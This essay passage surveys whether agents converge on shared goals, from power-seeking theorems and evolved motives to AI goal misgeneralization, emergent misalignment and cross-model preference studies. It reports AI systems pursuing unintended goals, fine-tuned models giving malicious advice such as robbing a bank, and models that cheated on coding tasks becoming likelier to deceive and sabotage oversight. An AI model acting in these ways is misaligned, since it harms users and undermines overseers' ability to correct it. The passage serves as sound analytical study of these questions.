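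A small calculation shows how such a tendency could arise. An agent comes to a fork where the left path leads to one end state and the right path leads to a choice of three. We know nothing about the agent's goals, so we draw the value it puts on each end state independently from the same continuous distribution, whatever its shape. Ties then have probability zero, and each of the four end states is equally likely to be the best. Three of them are on the right, so the agent goes right with probability 3/4. With ten end states on the right, the probability would be 10/11. If the end state on the left is being dead or switched off, most goals will favour staying alive.

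Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a more general result that doesn't depend on random draws. If an agent gives the four end states the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, the 4 is on the right in 18 of the 24 possible arrangements. The theorem covers agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. Under certain conditions, if the possibilities along one route include a copy of those along another, at least as many reshufflings of the rewards favour the first route as favour the second.

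The result applies more widely to agents that maximise their long-run average reward. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck in one state, while a living player can still reach thousands of others. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's own scoring. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but don't prove, that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

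### When is a useful thing worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that a thing can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he might well fail.

He then asks what an agent would do if its desires were random. In a single decision between two options, with no further choices to come, it is equally likely to prefer either. This is consistent with the fork, where the right-hand path has an advantage because the agent then gets to choose among three end states. If chance made that second choice instead, and the values were spread symmetrically around their average, the agent would go right only half the time.

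Gallow finds that agents with random desires are biased towards options that allow more choices later, towards keeping their present desires and, when there are at least three options, towards those that leave less to chance. To see why the third bias arises, suppose our uncertainty about how much an agent values any outcome has a standard deviation of σ. Our uncertainty about the value of an option with one sure outcome then also has a standard deviation of σ, but for an even gamble between two outcomes it is only σ/√2, or about 0.71σ, because the two values partly average out. The sure option is therefore more likely than the gamble to be either the best or the worst one available.

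He finds no bias towards survival, resources or technology as such. A highly disruptive agent might even leave more to chance by surviving than by ending its life.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the original idea. He treats power as the range of probabilities that an agent can bring about. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything another does and more. Survival usually counts as such a position, assuming that a living agent could do nothing and get the same results as if it had died. But an agent may care whether it is dead or alive but idle, and Gallow allows for such desires. The disagreement is therefore less about the mathematics than about whether an agent's goals can concern how an outcome comes about as well as the outcome itself.

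Many positions can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome should prefer the first position, because there it can rule that outcome out, while in the second its best chance of avoiding it is 5/6. An agent that wants only one particular outcome should prefer the second position, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Tarsney uses a general version of this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what agents with unknown goals will do.

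He makes an exception for near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would tempt most agents unless they already expected to do very well or had to sacrifice a great deal to get it. He thinks we may be able to predict relatively little from instrumental convergence in a world of many rivals, where even the strongest can't hope for that much power.

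In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to counting end states in this way. His argument also applies to the fork. If we replace the single end state on the left with a choice of nine harmless ones, such as counting sheep or counting goats, nine of the twelve end states are on the left, and by the same calculation three quarters of agents go left. A sensible agent may see little difference between counting sheep and counting goats, but then the values it assigns to the nine end states aren't independent, and the result depends on how finely we divide up the outcomes. The three end states on the right have the same problem if the agent doesn't care about what distinguishes them.

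Thorstad also doubts that reshuffled values tell us much about real agents. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. Whether a motive recurs depends on how minds acquire their values, which we can't learn by counting the values they might have had. An agent can also want some power without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

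The tendency to protect one's goals is also in dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent that gives up a goal isn't failing to pursue any of its goals, because the abandoned goal is no longer one of them. This may show that giving up a goal isn't irrational. But an agent that chooses by predicting outcomes will compare keeping the goal with giving it up while it still has that goal, and will judge both outcomes by it.

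Despite these criticisms, an agent that expects to make choices later still has some reason to keep its options open. How much it will give up to do so depends on what else it wants. This tendency makes agents alike only in what they want as a means to other goals.

### What would any evolved animal want?

Most animals can't work out that drinking will help them survive and reproduce. Natural selection has instead given them thirst, so they want to drink anyway. In this way, a means can become something an animal wants for its own sake.

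Such a want need not match its function exactly. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, cite the physiologist Derek Denton's point that a thirsty animal feels relief many minutes before its salt balance recovers. An antelope that kept drinking until its salt balance recovered would give predators at the waterhole more time to catch it.

Some motives seem hard for an evolved animal to do without. Any animal that moves needs something that makes it avoid damage, and Jablonka and Ginsburg note that individuals who feel no pain usually suffer injuries and die early. Animals also have to take in energy, and their lineages have to reproduce. But each of these needs has exceptions. Adult mayflies don't eat. Worker honeybees rarely reproduce, and they die after stinging a mammal. Many female octopuses stop eating while they guard their eggs, and die soon after the eggs hatch. An animal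 can also leave many descendants without wanting them, if it wants to mate and perhaps to look after its young.

Curiosity may also recur. Jablonka and Ginsburg study an open-ended kind of learning, in which an animal can learn the value of new combinations of sights, sounds and actions and build on what it learns. Such an animal benefits from information whose use it can't foresee. They argue that selection would therefore make exploration pleasant in itself, and adopt the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp's view that seeking is an emotion animals value for its own sake. As evidence, they mention the joy animals show when they can use their senses and move freely again after a period of deprivation.

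Curiosity is a stronger candidate to recur than most motives because it depends on a way of learning and not on a particular diet or habitat. Jablonka and Ginsburg hold that this kind of learning marks the presence of consciousness. That claim is disputed, but the argument about curiosity doesn't depend on it. A more serious difficulty is that exploration uses energy and exposes an animal to danger, so some species might do better with very little of it. And an agent that could calculate the value of information might explore just as much without enjoying it.

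### Would other species have our morals?

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed nearly as far as ours. He expected morality to vary between species. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Worker bees drive out the males when food runs short, and queens kill their rivals. He predicted that both species would converge at the general level of having a sense of duty but diverge in what they thought duty required.

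The philosopher Michael Ruse asked a similar question about extraterrestrials in a 1985 essay, *Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?* He thought intelligent social beings would probably have some kind of morality, since selection can favour cooperation anywhere, but that their rules about sex, for example, would depend on how they reproduced. A year later, he and the biologist Edward O. Wilson suggested that an alien species might consider it highly moral to eat one another's faeces. Some termites do something similar, feeding on what comes out of a nestmate's gut to replace essential microbes they lose when they moult.

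In 2006, the philosopher Sharon Street used evolution's influence on our values to argue against moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that don't depend on our attitudes. If there are such truths, either selection pushed our values towards them or it didn't. If it didn't, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values were largely correct. If it did, we need to explain how, and Street thinks there is a better explanation of why we have these values. Humans tend to think, for example, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and people who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not they ought to have cared. She suggests that if we had evolved more like lions, males might often have felt that the situation called for killing another male's young.

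Street's argument implies that animals should come to share some values if they raise young in similar conditions, but not if their ways of life differ. A realist can answer that reflection sometimes takes us beyond what selection favoured. In 2012 Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued that impartial concern for everyone's good is hard to explain as an adaptation, and that we may have reached it by reasoning. If they are right, other reflective species might reach it too, although this concern would compete with everything else they wanted.

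If Anyone Builds It includes a dialogue between two imaginary birds that insist on having a prime number of stones in their nests. One of them can imagine love and friendship arising in quite a few evolved species, but thinks humour arose by an unusual route and would be rare. She is less hopeful that machines would develop love or friendship, because engineers build them by such a different process. These are guesses, but attachment is a reasonable thing to expect in species with helpless young or lasting groups. Intelligence alone doesn't seem to be enough, since octopuses are intelligent but mostly live alone and never raise their hatched young.

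Even where conditions are similar, selection acts on what animals do, and different wants can produce the same behaviour. One bird might feed its chicks because it cares about them, and another because it can't resist an open beak. Both would raise their young equally well until a cuckoo laid an egg in the nest. The second bird would then keep feeding the cuckoo chick, while the first might stop if it could tell the difference. So two species can have motives that serve the same function and still want different things when circumstances change.

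### Would cooperation and fairness recur?

Cooperation has a better claim than most parts of morality, because its advantages depend mainly on how agents interact and not on what they are made of. Suppose that helping costs the helper *c* and gives the other agent a larger benefit *b*, and that after each exchange the two will meet again with probability *w*. If each helps for as long as the other does, each can expect a total of

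(*b* − *c*) / (1 − *w*)

An agent that accepts help once and gives nothing back gets *b* and then no more. Helping is therefore the better policy against such a partner if

*w* > *c*/*b*

If helping takes 1 unit from the helper and gives 3 to the recipient, two agents can sustain mutual help when their chance of meeting again is more than one in three. Such repeated exchange is the core of reciprocal altruism, which the biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1971. But if nobody else helps, an agent gains nothing by being the first to do so, so a population can also remain uncooperative.

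The American philosopher Brian Skyrms analysed fairness in a similar way in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996). Suppose two animals have to divide a carcass, and each demands a third, a half or two thirds of it. If their demands add up to more than the whole, they fight and get nothing. In a population where every animal demands half, each gets half. A newcomer that demands two thirds gets nothing, and one that demands a third gets only a third, so equal division is stable.

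A population split evenly between modest animals that demand a third and greedy ones that demand two thirds is also stable against newcomers that demand half. The modest always get a third. The greedy get two thirds when they meet a modest partner, which is half the time, so they also average a third. The newcomers get their half only from modest partners, so they average a quarter. In Skyrms's simulations of a game with ten slices, about 62 per cent of random starting populations ended up dividing equally. Fair division is therefore likely but not inevitable when the parties are equally placed.

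There is little sign so far that other animals care about fairness. In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported that capuchin monkeys often refused cucumber when a partner received a grape for the same task. But a 2024 meta-analysis by Oded Ritov and colleagues, which combined experiments on many species, found no evidence that animals reject food because a division is unequal.

Neither calculation requires the agents to care about fairness or about each other. An agent that wanted only mines would help a neighbour only as long as it expected enough help in return. Selection might produce real concern for others because such concern makes an animal a more reliable partner, but cooperative behaviour alone doesn't show that this has happened.

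### Would competition favour wanting intelligence?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 online essay that draws on the British philosopher Nick Land, argues that competition would favour the same motive in agents of any origin. It accepts that a highly intelligent agent could want only paperclips. But it predicts that when agents compete and improve themselves, those with goals that directly reward intelligence, better models of the world and keeping options open will have an advantage.

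An agent whose goal is to make paperclips has to keep track of what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes. It also has to resist changes that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips, and hold off rivals that don't have to do either. On this view, intelligence begins as a means and becomes an end, as drinking did for thirsty animals.

One reply is that an agent can pursue intelligence first and make its paperclips later. Suppose two agents double whatever they invest each year. The first invests everything, and the second spends 1 per cent of its wealth each year on paperclips. After a hundred years, the second has

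0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

times as much as the first, and after a thousand years it has less than a ten-thousandth as much. But a third agent that also wants paperclips, and is willing to wait a thousand years before making any, will keep up with the first. In this model, competition favours patience, whatever the patient agents are waiting for.

The essay anticipates this reply by arguing that agents also have to preserve their goals through deep changes in their understanding of the world, which puts an agent with a goal as narrow as paperclips at a disadvantage. If the disadvantage came to 1 per cent a year, even the patient agent would fall behind. Nobody has measured it, though, and it could be close to zero for an agent that can put off deciding what counts as a paperclip until it is ready to make some. An agent that wants intelligence for its own sake might have the same difficulty, since its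 idea of intelligence could change too.

One reader of the essay offered ants as a counterexample. Ants are very successful because they are well suited to their particular surroundings. If simple programs could copy themselves quickly and with few resources, vast numbers of them might likewise outcompete a few very clever agents. Someone in the same discussion replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. This is a good answer if the contest is for control, but selection can also favor large numbers.

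Competition might also end early. If an agent with a narrow goal defeated all its rivals, nothing would be left to replace it. The essay responds that keeping this position would still require great intelligence, because the winner would have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully predict. But the winner could be intelligent without valuing intelligence for its own sake.

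Humans provide mixed evidence that goals broaden as minds become more capable. The essay suggests that an urge to explore the next valley has grown into an interest in the early universe, but humans also built Las Vegas, a city centred on gambling and entertainment. The essay names several findings that would count against its view, such as agents with rigid, narrow goals regularly beating intelligence-optimising agents in complex environments.

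### Wanting the same thing and wanting the same outcome

If many minds did come to want survival, resources, knowledge and success for their own offspring, they would want the same kinds of thing, but not necessarily the same outcomes. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant illustrated the difference with a pledge attributed to Francis I of France about Charles V, king of Spain and Holy Roman Emperor. Francis supposedly declared that he wanted what Charles wanted, but each wanted Milan for himself.

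Each king could have expressed his desire in the same words, "I want to rule Milan", just as Ann and Ben could both say that they wanted the last apple. Since only one of them could rule the city, having the same desire put the kings in conflict, and their armies fought over Milan repeatedly.

Whether matching motives lead to conflict depends on what the agents want and how much of it there is.

| Motive | Can two agents with this motive both be satisfied? |
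|---|---|
| Survival | Usually, unless one threatens the other or there is too little to live on |
| Knowledge | Usually, since one agent can learn a fact without the other losing it |
| Resources | Only while there is enough for both |
| Success of one's own offspring | Only while the offspring don't compete |
| Fair division | Yes, if they agree on what is fair |
| Power over events | Only if they want compatible outcomes or defer to each other |

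Tarsney gives an example in which power causes no conflict. A group of friends order a pizza, and each is so deferential that they would accept any toppings another suggested. Each friend then has absolute power over the pizza. But if they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person could be sure of getting their choice only if the others couldn't prevent it.

Agents with different motives can also want the same outcome. An agent that cares about a forest and a neighbour who only dislikes noise might both oppose a mine. And some differences make it easier to live together. A species that needed salt water and one that needed fresh water could share a planet more easily than two species that depended on the same rivers.

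## Does training on the same task give AI systems the same goals?

Training, like natural selection, acts on a system's behavior rather than its goals. Two goals that would lead to the same actions in every training situation earn the same reward. Two systems could therefore train on the same task, reach the same score and have different goals.

### One behaviour, many goals

Suppose a robot learns to choose between two boxes and gets a reward for taking the heavier one. During training the heavy box is always blue and the light box is always red. The robot's own goal might concern weight, colour or some mixture, so let a box be worth

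*U* = *wh* + (1 − *w*)*b*

where *h* is 1 for the heavy box and 0 for the light one, *b* is 1 for blue and 0 for red, and *w* is a number between 0 and 1. The table shows what happens when someone later swaps the colours.

| Situation | Value of heavy box | Value of light box | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: heavy box is blue | 1 | 0 | Heavy, for every *w* |
| Later: heavy box is red | *w* | 1 − *w* | Heavy if *w* is above 1/2, light if it is below |

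Every value of *w* fits the training perfectly. A robot that cares only about weight and one that cares only about blue would have identical records until the colours changed.

The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that the same policy, or rule for what to do in each situation, can be optimal under many reward functions. In the extreme case, every policy is optimal if the reward is always zero.

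Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling all the rewards changes nothing about what an agent prefers. The ambiguity between weight and colour is more serious, but an observer can remove it by watching an agent that always chooses well in enough different situations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a third kind, which arises when the agent might choose badly. They treat an agent as a reward function *R* together with a planner *p*, the procedure that turns *R* into a policy π:

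*p*(*R*) = π

The box-choosing robot might want heavy boxes and pick the best option, want light boxes and always pick the worst, or want nothing and follow a fixed rule. All three descriptions can match its behaviour in every possible situation, so observing more of its behaviour can't show which one is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest description doesn't reliably pick out the right one, because the description with everything reversed is about as simple as the sensible one, and some of the empty descriptions are simpler still. Part of their argument is informal, since it measures simplicity using a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has precisely defined. But they make a good case that an observer has to make assumptions about how rational the agent is.

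Which description is right would matter if the robot's planning later improved, even if its current behaviour fits all of them. A robot that wanted heavy boxes would carry on as before, while one that had wanted light boxes and chosen badly would start taking the light ones.

None of this shows that separately trained systems will have different goals. If the reward is consistent with several goals, something else must determine which one a system learns, such as the network's design, the learning method or how easy each feature is to detect. Systems that share these may all learn the same goal, including one that nobody intended.

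### Food, love and descendants

Natural selection favours reproduction, but it works through wants such as thirst. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) observe that people care more about things like food and love than about how many descendants they have. Today many people use contraception and eat more than is good for them.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that training tends to produce substitutes like these because a substitute can be easier to recognise than the real target and can give feedback more often. For example, an animal gets feedback on eating every day, but it would take a generation or more to find out how many grandchildren it has. They cite work by Satinder Singh and others showing that an agent with limited experience or computing power can do better on the real target by training on a substitute.

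The comparison is loose, because selection works on genes that build a brain, which then does its own learning, whereas training changes a network's connections directly. Langosco and colleagues wanted to see whether the same thing would happen in trained networks.

### The coin at the end of the level

The researchers used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points of reward, and nothing else earned any. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. After training, the researchers put it in random places. The agent still jumped and dodged competently, but it usually went past the coin to the end of the level. It picked up the coin only somewhat more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have by accident.

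To test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Two parts of one system, trained together on the same reward, had come to track different things, and neither tracked the coin.

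Two more of their experiments show other ways an agent can learn an unintended goal. In one, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. In the other, an agent was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which needed a key, and it trained with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers tested it with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, pursuing the means to its reward even when extra keys were useless.

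These results held across several training runs that started from different random settings. The same training therefore repeatedly produced the same target, though not the one the researchers had rewarded. This is evidence of convergence among agents of one design, but it does not show what agents of a different design would have learned.

More varied training helped a great deal. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent far more likely to go for it after training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examined training methods that favour levels where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In similar mazes, it again found that agents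 which missed the intended goal were often still competent enough to pursue the substitute.

"Goal" has a modest meaning in these experiments. Langosco and colleagues count an agent as having a goal if its behaviour is more probable assuming it is pursuing some reward than assuming it is following an arbitrary rule. They calculated this only for a small grid world. The CoinRun agent may have had only a flexible habit of moving right.

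The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin as its example of a system that learns the wrong general lesson from its training. The nearest parallel in language models arises when a model that already behaves well is fine-tuned, meaning it gets a small amount of further training.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

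*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When someone asked a model fine-tuned on wrong answers about cars for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Copies fine-tuned on correct answers didn't change in this way. All the copies started out identical, so the difference must come from the fine-tuning.

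Wang and colleagues also got the effect from reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score and never sees a bad answer written by someone else. Because a score contains little information, they suspect that the malicious pattern was already in the model and easy to bring out. In a model trained on insecure code, about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the pattern.

It is less clear how much general ability survives. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a bad character changed a model's conduct in many contexts but preserved its general capabilities. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, each the largest in its family. The models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, and stopping training early usually avoided misalignment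 while keeping over 90 per cent of their performance on the task. In the OpenAI team's reinforcement learning experiments, however, models became less coherent as training went on, so the team used earlier versions.

Part of the trouble is measurement. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that the usual tests can count a loss of ability as misalignment, and that the measured rates depend on the choice of questions, judge and threshold. This may be one reason *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found emergent misalignment in every model and subject it tested, at rates between about 17 and 35 per cent. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, across eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates behaved quite differently.

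### A new goal or a new role?

A language model learns from text by many kinds of people and can write in any of their voices. Developers then train it to answer as a helpful assistant. On one account, emergent misalignment is a switch from the role of the assistant to that of a worse character.

The OpenAI team has the best evidence for this. They broke down GPT-4o's internal activity into features and found one, which they called the toxic persona, that was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening this feature in the original model produced misalignment, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* likewise found that features connected with role-play and sarcasm became more active, while those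 connected with being an assistant became less active. But most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with alignment.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes the account. It found that a model's answers were more malicious the closer a question was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's representations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73. If the model had simply taken on an evil character, one would expect malicious answers whatever the question.

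Other results suggest that the new role, if there is one, is not very coherent. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) asked fine-tuned models about themselves, and most gave varied and inaccurate answers, such as naming the wrong developer. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) fine-tuned one model on six datasets. After training on some, the model described itself as misaligned and endorsed its own harmful answers, but after training on others, its description of itself didn't match its behavior.

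Emergent misalignment may also involve more than playing a character. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared emergently misaligned models with models trained to play a character. Playing a character had surprisingly little effect on what a model internally treated as true, while emergent misalignment changed it broadly, including on topics well outside the subject of the fine-tuning.

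A shift in what a model treats as true is not a new final goal. An agent with a goal adapts its methods to new circumstances to bring about the same outcome, as the CoinRun agent did when it reached the right-hand end of unfamiliar levels. Most tests of emergent misalignment score single answers, and it is hard to think of an outcome that a model would bring about by telling a stranger to rob a bank. The evidence fits a partial, unstable change of role better than a change of goal. The OpenAI team found behavior closer to goal pursuit in models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. These models showed no broad misalignment but were more likely to deceive and to sabotage oversight.

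### Do models from different developers prefer the same things?

Although training can make similar systems differ, models from different developers often give similar answers when researchers ask what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models many pairs of outcomes from a set of 500 and asked which outcome in each pair they would prefer. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property.

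They then fitted each model's answers with a set of scores. Each outcome *x* has an average score μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers, and the probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. The fit improved as models became more capable. Preferences that go round in a circle, with *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*, made up less than 1 per cent of the sampled triples in the largest models. More capable models also had scores that were more like each other's.

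The two trends may be connected. If weak models answer partly at random, their scores will differ even if the models have the same underlying preferences. An observed correlation roughly equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measurements' reliabilities. With a true correlation of 0.8, two models whose scores each have a reliability of 0.5 would show a correlation of only 0.4, while a reliability of 0.9 would give 0.72. Some of the apparent convergence could therefore come from models becoming more consistent, without any change in what they prefer.

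Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for disagreement by generating requests that set two reasonable values against each other. In one, a manager wants a paragraph promising the board, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered, and another model scored how far each answer favoured each value. At least one pair of models clearly disagreed in about 73 per cent of some 300,000 scenarios, and answers diverged substantially across most of the models in about 23 per cent.

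The first figure is less striking than it looks, because twelve models make 66 pairs. If each pair disagreed independently in only 2 per cent of scenarios, at least one pair would disagree in

1 − 0.98⁶⁶ ≈ 0.74

of them. Real pairs aren't independent, but the figure is compatible with quite rare disagreement between any two models. The second figure is better evidence of real differences, though the scenarios were designed to be difficult.

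Some of the differences were between developers. Ethical responsibility was expressed more often by Anthropic's Claude models, emotional depth by Google's Gemini models, and efficiency by OpenAI's models. Even the five OpenAI models, all trained to follow the same published specification, disagreed strongly with one another in more than 26,000 scenarios. Zhang and colleagues attribute many such disagreements to principles in the specification that conflict or are open to interpretation.

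*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) seems to contradict them. It gave ten American and Chinese models 3,000 everyday dilemmas and found that the values expressed in their decisions correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models. But models can have nearly identical overall profiles and still make different individual decisions. Two models might each put honesty before kindness in 60 per cent of cases, but not in the same cases. Everyday dilemmas may also have obvious answers that most models would give.

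Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (August 2026) tested 20 models from 10 providers in *AI Revealed Preferences*. The models had to start work on whatever they chose, so the choices were not hypothetical. When the models chose which question to answer, their rankings of ten types of question had a median correlation of about 0.79. They tended to prefer explaining concepts and to avoid making ethical judgments. When they chose between realistic work tasks from nine sectors of the economy, the correlations were mostly around 0.5 to 0.6, and for several pairs of models they were close to zero or slightly negative.

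The models differed most when they had the most freedom to act. When told to write whatever they liked, they produced 400 essays, and another model labelled 84 per cent of them "contemplative". With free time and access to tools, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Similarity in what models write is therefore a poor guide to how similarly they will act.

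### Ability, text or deliberate training?

At least three things could explain why models agree as much as they do. Greater ability might itself lead to certain preferences. Models might pick up preferences from the human text they all learn from, and this shared text also complicates comparisons of their representations. Or developers might be training them to behave in similar ways.

The case for ability is the weakest, although agreement between models does rise with ability in *Utility Engineering*. More capable models also tend to have learned from more text, and often more of the same text, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this overlap explains the agreement, rather than ability. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, weaker models tended to agree with other weaker models about work tasks, and stronger models with stronger ones. Random answers alone wouldn't make weak models agree with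 each other, but models of similar ability often come from the same period, when developers were using similar methods.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that early training has lasting effects. Reward models learn to score answers as people would, and then help to train other models. In the study, those built on Meta's Llama favoured words to do with agency, such as competence and success, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words to do with communion, such as warmth and friendship. The difference remained when both had the same fine-tuning on the same human preferences, so identical training on different base models need not produce identical values. The text used in early training may not be the cause, because Llama and Gemma also differ in design.

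Deliberate training probably explains some of the agreement too. All 20 models in *AI Revealed Preferences* preferred questions where a good answer could be very helpful and avoided those where an answer could do harm, which is what developers aim for. Other preferences, such as a dislike of work in real estate, are harder to explain this way. The researchers think many of the preferences are by-products of training, but they couldn't test this because they had no access to base models, which have learned only to predict text.

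Later stages of training can also override earlier ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) built four models whose early training differed in how it portrayed AI systems. Some behaved much better than others at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets.

The three explanations predict different results, but to separate them researchers would have to vary each factor while holding the others fixed. They could train models from scratch on two bodies of text that express different preferences, fine-tune copies of each model towards two different sets of behaviour, and repeat this at several model sizes and with several random starts.

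| Explanation | Models that should agree most |
|---|---|
| Greater ability | The largest, even with different text and different fine-tuning |
| Shared text | Those with the same text, even before fine-tuning |
| Deliberate training | Those with the same fine-tuning, even with different text |

More than one pattern could appear at once. Two bodies of human writing would still have much in common, so the strictest version would include agents that learned in a simulated world without any human text. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) takes an easier approach, using a regression on 106 existing models to estimate how their values vary with size, fine-tuning and model family. But models in a family share their text, design and developer's methods, and a regression can't separate the effects of these factors when they always occur together.

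### What stated preferences reveal

Most of this evidence comes from asking models what they prefer. Answers that reflect goals should stay much the same when the setting changes. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models ranked 50 outcomes in mostly the same order across different kinds of work, such as writing a news article or a video script, but that exchange rates like this one changed by large factors. The ranking may reflect a real disposition, but the ten-to-one ratio should not be taken literally.

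Models' priorities also change when a question becomes more concrete. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) gave ten models an abstract questionnaire and then specific value conflicts. The models gave more weight to established practice, personal agency and the welfare of people close at hand in the conflicts than in the questionnaire.

A more demanding test is whether a model will act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) compared the work models did when a highly ranked outcome was at stake with the work they did when a low-ranked one was. In 8,400 blind comparisons, the higher stakes had no reliable effect on quality. The models might already have been doing their best, or might not have believed that the outcomes were real. They might also have been ranking outcomes from knowledge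 of what people value, with no tendency to bring any of them about. Two models that agreed in this way would share that knowledge, which is a similarity in representation.

A better test would attach a drawback to the preferred outcome, such as a longer task or a lower score, and change the steps needed to reach it. A model that wanted the outcome for its own sake should accept at least a small drawback to get it, and should find another way when the usual one is blocked. If models from separate developers accepted drawbacks for the same outcomes in many unrelated settings, that would be much stronger evidence of shared goals than matching answers to a questionnaire.
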